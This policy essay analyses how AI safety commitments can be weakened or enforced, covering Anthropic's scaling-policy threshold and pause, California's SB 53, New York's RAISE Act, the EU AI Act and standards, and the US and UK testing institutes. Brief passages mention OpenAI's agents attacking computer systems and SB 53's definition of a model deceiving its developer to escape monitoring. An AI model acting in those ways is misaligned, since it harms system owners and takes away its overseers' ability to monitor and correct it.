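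If the developer that pauses was already much safer than the others, with a risk of 0.5%, the total starts at about 4.4%. Each rival's risk would then only have to rise from 2% to about 2.25% to cancel the benefit of the pause. That might happen if the safer developer stopped sharing safety research or lost its influence on regulators. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a company that is more careful than the rest, but any company can believe that about itself, and outsiders have trouble checking.

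### Anthropic meets its own threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" progress at double the usual rate, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

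On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October Anthropic had warned that it might notice a major acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so securities law may again have led the company to tell the public something that its voluntary policy had not.

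METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who were involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders cannot properly check the November decision because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models.

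Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a pause. Under the July policy, Anthropic should now:

- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models;
- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- test its models systematically for dangerous goals;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
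- report on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

The stronger measures are in the column for the whole industry. They include a convincing argument that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has to delay for these measures only if one of its two competitor situations applies. The 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, at which the company had promised not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards.

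The timing is also loose. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Its November decision was about future models, so the 30-day period may not have started. The filing said only that the company was "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 policy had promised a pause for a similar reason. The pause also went further than some readers of the company's plans expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

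The pause is good evidence that a company can give up a commitment and still act on the concern behind it. But the announcement was about general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training. Since Anthropic had no duty to start the pause, it can probably end it without breaking a promise.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it could miss a dangerous model if better methods let developers train it with less computing power. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

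A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside testers and internal governance. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying.

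The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A model that earned $10 million a day would earn enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation in less than two and a half hours. Being sued and having to hand over documents might deter a company more than the penalty.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, who are among the people most likely to notice a breach. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

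Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on computer systems, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026, might therefore fall outside the definition. Bonta's suit over that attack relies on older laws.

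A company that writes its own safety policy also gets the first chance to interpret any vague wording in it. An early example came in February 2026, when Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

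### How to weaken a policy lawfully

SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards. Suppose a developer's framework gives outside testers four weeks with each new model. If the developer gives them only one week so it can launch sooner, it has violated its framework, and the attorney general can sue.

Suppose instead that the developer first amends the framework to promise testers one week of access. It publishes the new text within 30 days and explains that automated tests have made longer access unnecessary. It then gives the testers one week and launches the same model on the same day. The developer has complied with SB 53 as long as its explanation is not misleading. The testers lose three weeks in both cases, but here the public has a dated record of the change.

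That document rules out the silent abandonment that was possible at xAI. It also requires someone to sign off on a reason that journalists, employees and later courts can compare with the facts, but it gives nobody a consent right.

A company can also choose which of its promises to make legally binding. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The legal duty to follow a published framework presumably applies to those documents, which would leave the better-known scaling policy voluntary. Misleading statements by Anthropic about how it manages catastrophic risk could still break the law wherever they appear.

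### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature went further at first. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could not have removed that limit by rewriting their own policies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

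The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still satisfy the act by other means.

| | California | New York | European Union |
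|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
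| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |

Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The signatory still writes the criteria for that judgment, as in California, and must record how and why it changes them. But it must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion. On paper, European officials could therefore reject a weakened framework, which officials in California could read but not reject.

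### Federal preemption and the White House Accord

Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Anthropic still treated SB 53 as a law it had to follow in its July 2026 policy. But a promise that depends on SB 53 has the same weakness as one that depended on Delaware's old two-thirds rule, because legislators can take the protection away.

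The federal government's approach has been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

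SB 53 lacks a regular outside check on whether a company follows its policy, which an auditor could provide. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that misses the deadline breaks a political promise but no law. Falsely telling customers that it had an independent auditor would be a greater legal risk, since Bonta is already suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading assurances.

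## AI safety standards held by government institutes and standards bodies

An auditor that a company hires and can replace has a reason not to upset that company. Governments have tried to avoid this problem by giving the work to public bodies. The United States and Britain each set up an institute to test advanced models, and the European Union asked two standards organizations to write technical rules for AI. A company cannot rewrite a standard that one of these bodies holds, but the body's own custodians can also change direction.

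### The American institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which did not need a vote in Congress. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing models, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Within days, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of the work.

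The US AI Safety Institute could not give companies orders, so it relied on voluntary agreements. It signed these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which immediately removed the basis for the reporting duty. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it within an existing agency, and the department could keep it, close it or give it a new task.

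On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported in late May that a draft announcement kept largely the same responsibilities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behavior and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

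Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the same announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. For about a year, MacKenzie's reading fitted the testing work better, since the center kept evaluating advanced models. The larger changes to its work came in 2026, and most were unrelated to the new name.

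| Date | Name or stated purpose | Staff, agreements and work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Developers no longer have to report their tests |
| June 2025 | Second name, with new tasks concerning foreign AI and foreign regulation | Testing continues |
| April 2026 | No change | The White House removes a new director after four days |
| May 2026 | No change | The Commerce Department deletes a web page section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
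| June 2026 | No change | The administration stops the center from publishing its reports on models |
| Autumn 2026 | Third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Officials begin reporting informally to the White House |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports the events of April to June 2026. Deleting the web page section did not necessarily end the agreements, and Transformer's sources said the testing continued. The center's third name, which uses the president's preferred term for AI, changed little by itself. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins its description of the center's mission with the 2025 wording, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

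The halt to the reports matters most for anyone trying to check a company's safety claims. The center still publishes advice on how to run tests. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Such guidance helps companies that want to test well, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model passed.

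### Who controls the center

The director removed in April was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. There was also a reasonable concern that he would have overseen tests of his former employer and its rivals, but he served only four days, which left little time to see how he would handle that. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's head has since also been acting director.

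In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money.

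The second view has some merit. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, Transformer found that the center's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the outcome. An office nearer to the president might be listened to. But once it stops publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored its advice or the office changed that advice to suit them.

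Industry capture does not obviously explain all this. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may prefer a weak federal tester to strict state laws, but it would gain little if the tester kept its favorable results secret.

### A statute that Congress has not passed

FedScoop points out that the center lacks formal authorization from Congress. In February 2026 two senators proposed a bill to authorize it, described in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). In June the House science committee unanimously advanced another such bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would rename the center again.

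The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Authorizing either amount would not guarantee the money, because Congress decides each year how much an agency gets.

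A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license the outside organizations that audit AI developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. According to Transformer, the draft lost most of its chance of passing this Congress because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

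None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that a technology industry coalition asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards after the November elections. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

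A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026. If Congress had established the center without requiring it to publish its findings, the administration could have stopped the reports just as easily. A useful statute would require the center to publish its findings by a deadline, such as 60 days after each evaluation, and let it remove only dangerous details and trade secrets. Outsiders could then see when a report was late, as KDE can with a release of Qt. Protecting the director from dismissal would be harder, because the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of limits on a president's power to remove officials.

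### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. The government put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

That narrowed the institute's scope on paper, but it kept testing advanced models for the dangers that had led to its creation. In July 2025 it also launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American center found. The center may have found problems that the companies did not publish, so the comparison shows more about how visible each body's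 work is than about how skilled it is.

Stronger legal protection does not explain the British institute's steadier record. Ministers renamed it without an act of Parliament, and it has no direct regulatory powers. It has much more money than the American center, however. ABC News puts the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer includes a loan that raises the American figure to about $15 million this year, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

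The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Such closeness to political leaders therefore does not by itself ruin a testing body, but a future prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could cut its budget or restrict what it publishes.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the act requires suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not specify a maximum error rate. A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, so these standards do not directly govern the dangers that the American and British institutes test for. The standards are still relevant here because of how the EU divides the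 power to change them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organizations. For the AI Act it did so in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies vote on them.
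3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the act and its own request. If the standard is good enough, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a *harmonised standard* with legal effect.
4. A company that follows the cited standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

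A company may ignore the standard but must then prove compliance some other way. The maker of the hiring software would likely find it cheaper to follow a recognized test than to persuade officials that its own is just as good. Most companies will probably choose the standard, which gives the people who write it a great deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard resembles ICANN's consent right over .org. The Commission can also act after it cites a standard. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

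### Who writes the standards

Companies do not vote on the final text. CEN and CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025), and larger countries' votes count for more. A 2022 EU regulation reserves the main decisions on harmonised standards for national bodies. Legislators wanted that rule partly because companies could vote directly at ETSI, a third European standards organization.

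Working groups of experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards earlier. The experts' employers normally pay for their time, and a large company can afford to send someone to meetings for years, but a small charity usually cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. It then complained to the Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominated the work.

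The group had asked the Commission for one working group's agendas and minutes and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. This reply supports the complaint better than a count of seats does, because the Commission cannot easily detect an imbalance without that information. The Commission does require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included smaller companies and civil society, but in these reports the organizations assess themselves.

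A committee can have a majority of industry experts without being captured by industry. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests work, and a standard must be possible to apply if it is to protect anyone. A commentary by adamleonsmith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Industry influence would be most worrying if it made the standards vague. For instance, every national body could vote in good faith for a standard that requires the hiring company to "have a procedure" for measuring errors but sets no limit on them.

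Seven Commission officials have registered as observers on the committee. They can warn the experts that a draft conflicts with the act, but they have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, so it can reject a standard that fails those requirements but has little power over a weak one that meets them.

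### Delay, and the Commission's fallback

The standards were due by August 2025, but by April of that year CEN and CENELEC expected to finish them in 2026. Commentators attribute the delay to the complexity of the work, the short timetable and the need for agreement among so many people. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. A smaller group might also make it easier for a few employers to shape the text.

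Completion alone does not give a standard legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its own review comes afterwards.

The delay in drafting standards has also affected the EU AI Act itself. Companies argued that they could not prepare for requirements whose details had not been written, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A private standards committee has no authority to suspend an EU law, but its lateness gave legislators a reason to do so. Someone who wanted weaker regulation could therefore benefit from slow drafting without winning a vote.

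Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, as a fallback for harmonised standards. Following either gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission can issue specifications if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no standard cited in the Official Journal that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications. Companies that don't follow them must show that their own methods are at least equivalent.

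The Commission can use this fallback without the cooperation of the organizations that failed to deliver. But it would have to find experts to write the rules, and many of the best qualified may already work for AI companies or sit on JTC 21. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal its own specifications, or the parts that overlap.

### An executive order, a statute or a standard under a statute

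| Legal basis | Who can change it | How fast | How it can weaken without a formal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The same day | Officials replace staff or stop publishing |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president's signature in the United States | Often months or years | Legislators withhold money, or officials do only the minimum |
| Standard under a statute | The standards bodies revise the text; the Commission can withdraw its legal effect; legislators can change the law above it | Often years for a new text, less for a withdrawal | The committee works slowly or writes vague tests |

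The European arrangement comes closest to charity law's distinction between a purpose and the means of achieving it. If a required test stops working, the committee can replace it without legislators reopening the purpose. A company that wants to weaken the purpose has to persuade the Parliament and the member states. However, technical rules that take years to revise may be badly out of date for AI.

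The American center, by contrast, has few binding rules. This lets it adapt quickly, but it also let the administration end public reporting without a vote or an explanation.

### Why an elected government should be free to change direction

A new government that reverses a policy is not always breaking a promise. Biden issued his AI order without a vote in Congress, so it is hard to see why his successor should have needed one to revoke it. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and voters elected Trump. If an outgoing president could set AI policy for the next twenty years, elections would matter less, and the officials left in charge would answer to no one voters could remove.

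The new policy also has serious arguments in its favor. Lutnick said in May 2025 that people should have somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Someone who believes that regulation would slow useful technology or help China can reasonably prefer voluntary testing. A government that thinks its predecessor overestimated the danger should be able to change the policy, and a later government should be able to change it back.

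This argument is much weaker as a defense of hiding test results. Federal crash testers publish their results, which voters can use whether they want stricter or looser car rules. Congress could let each president decide what to do about a dangerous model while requiring the center to publish what it found. A later Congress could repeal that requirement, but its members would have to do so in a public vote.
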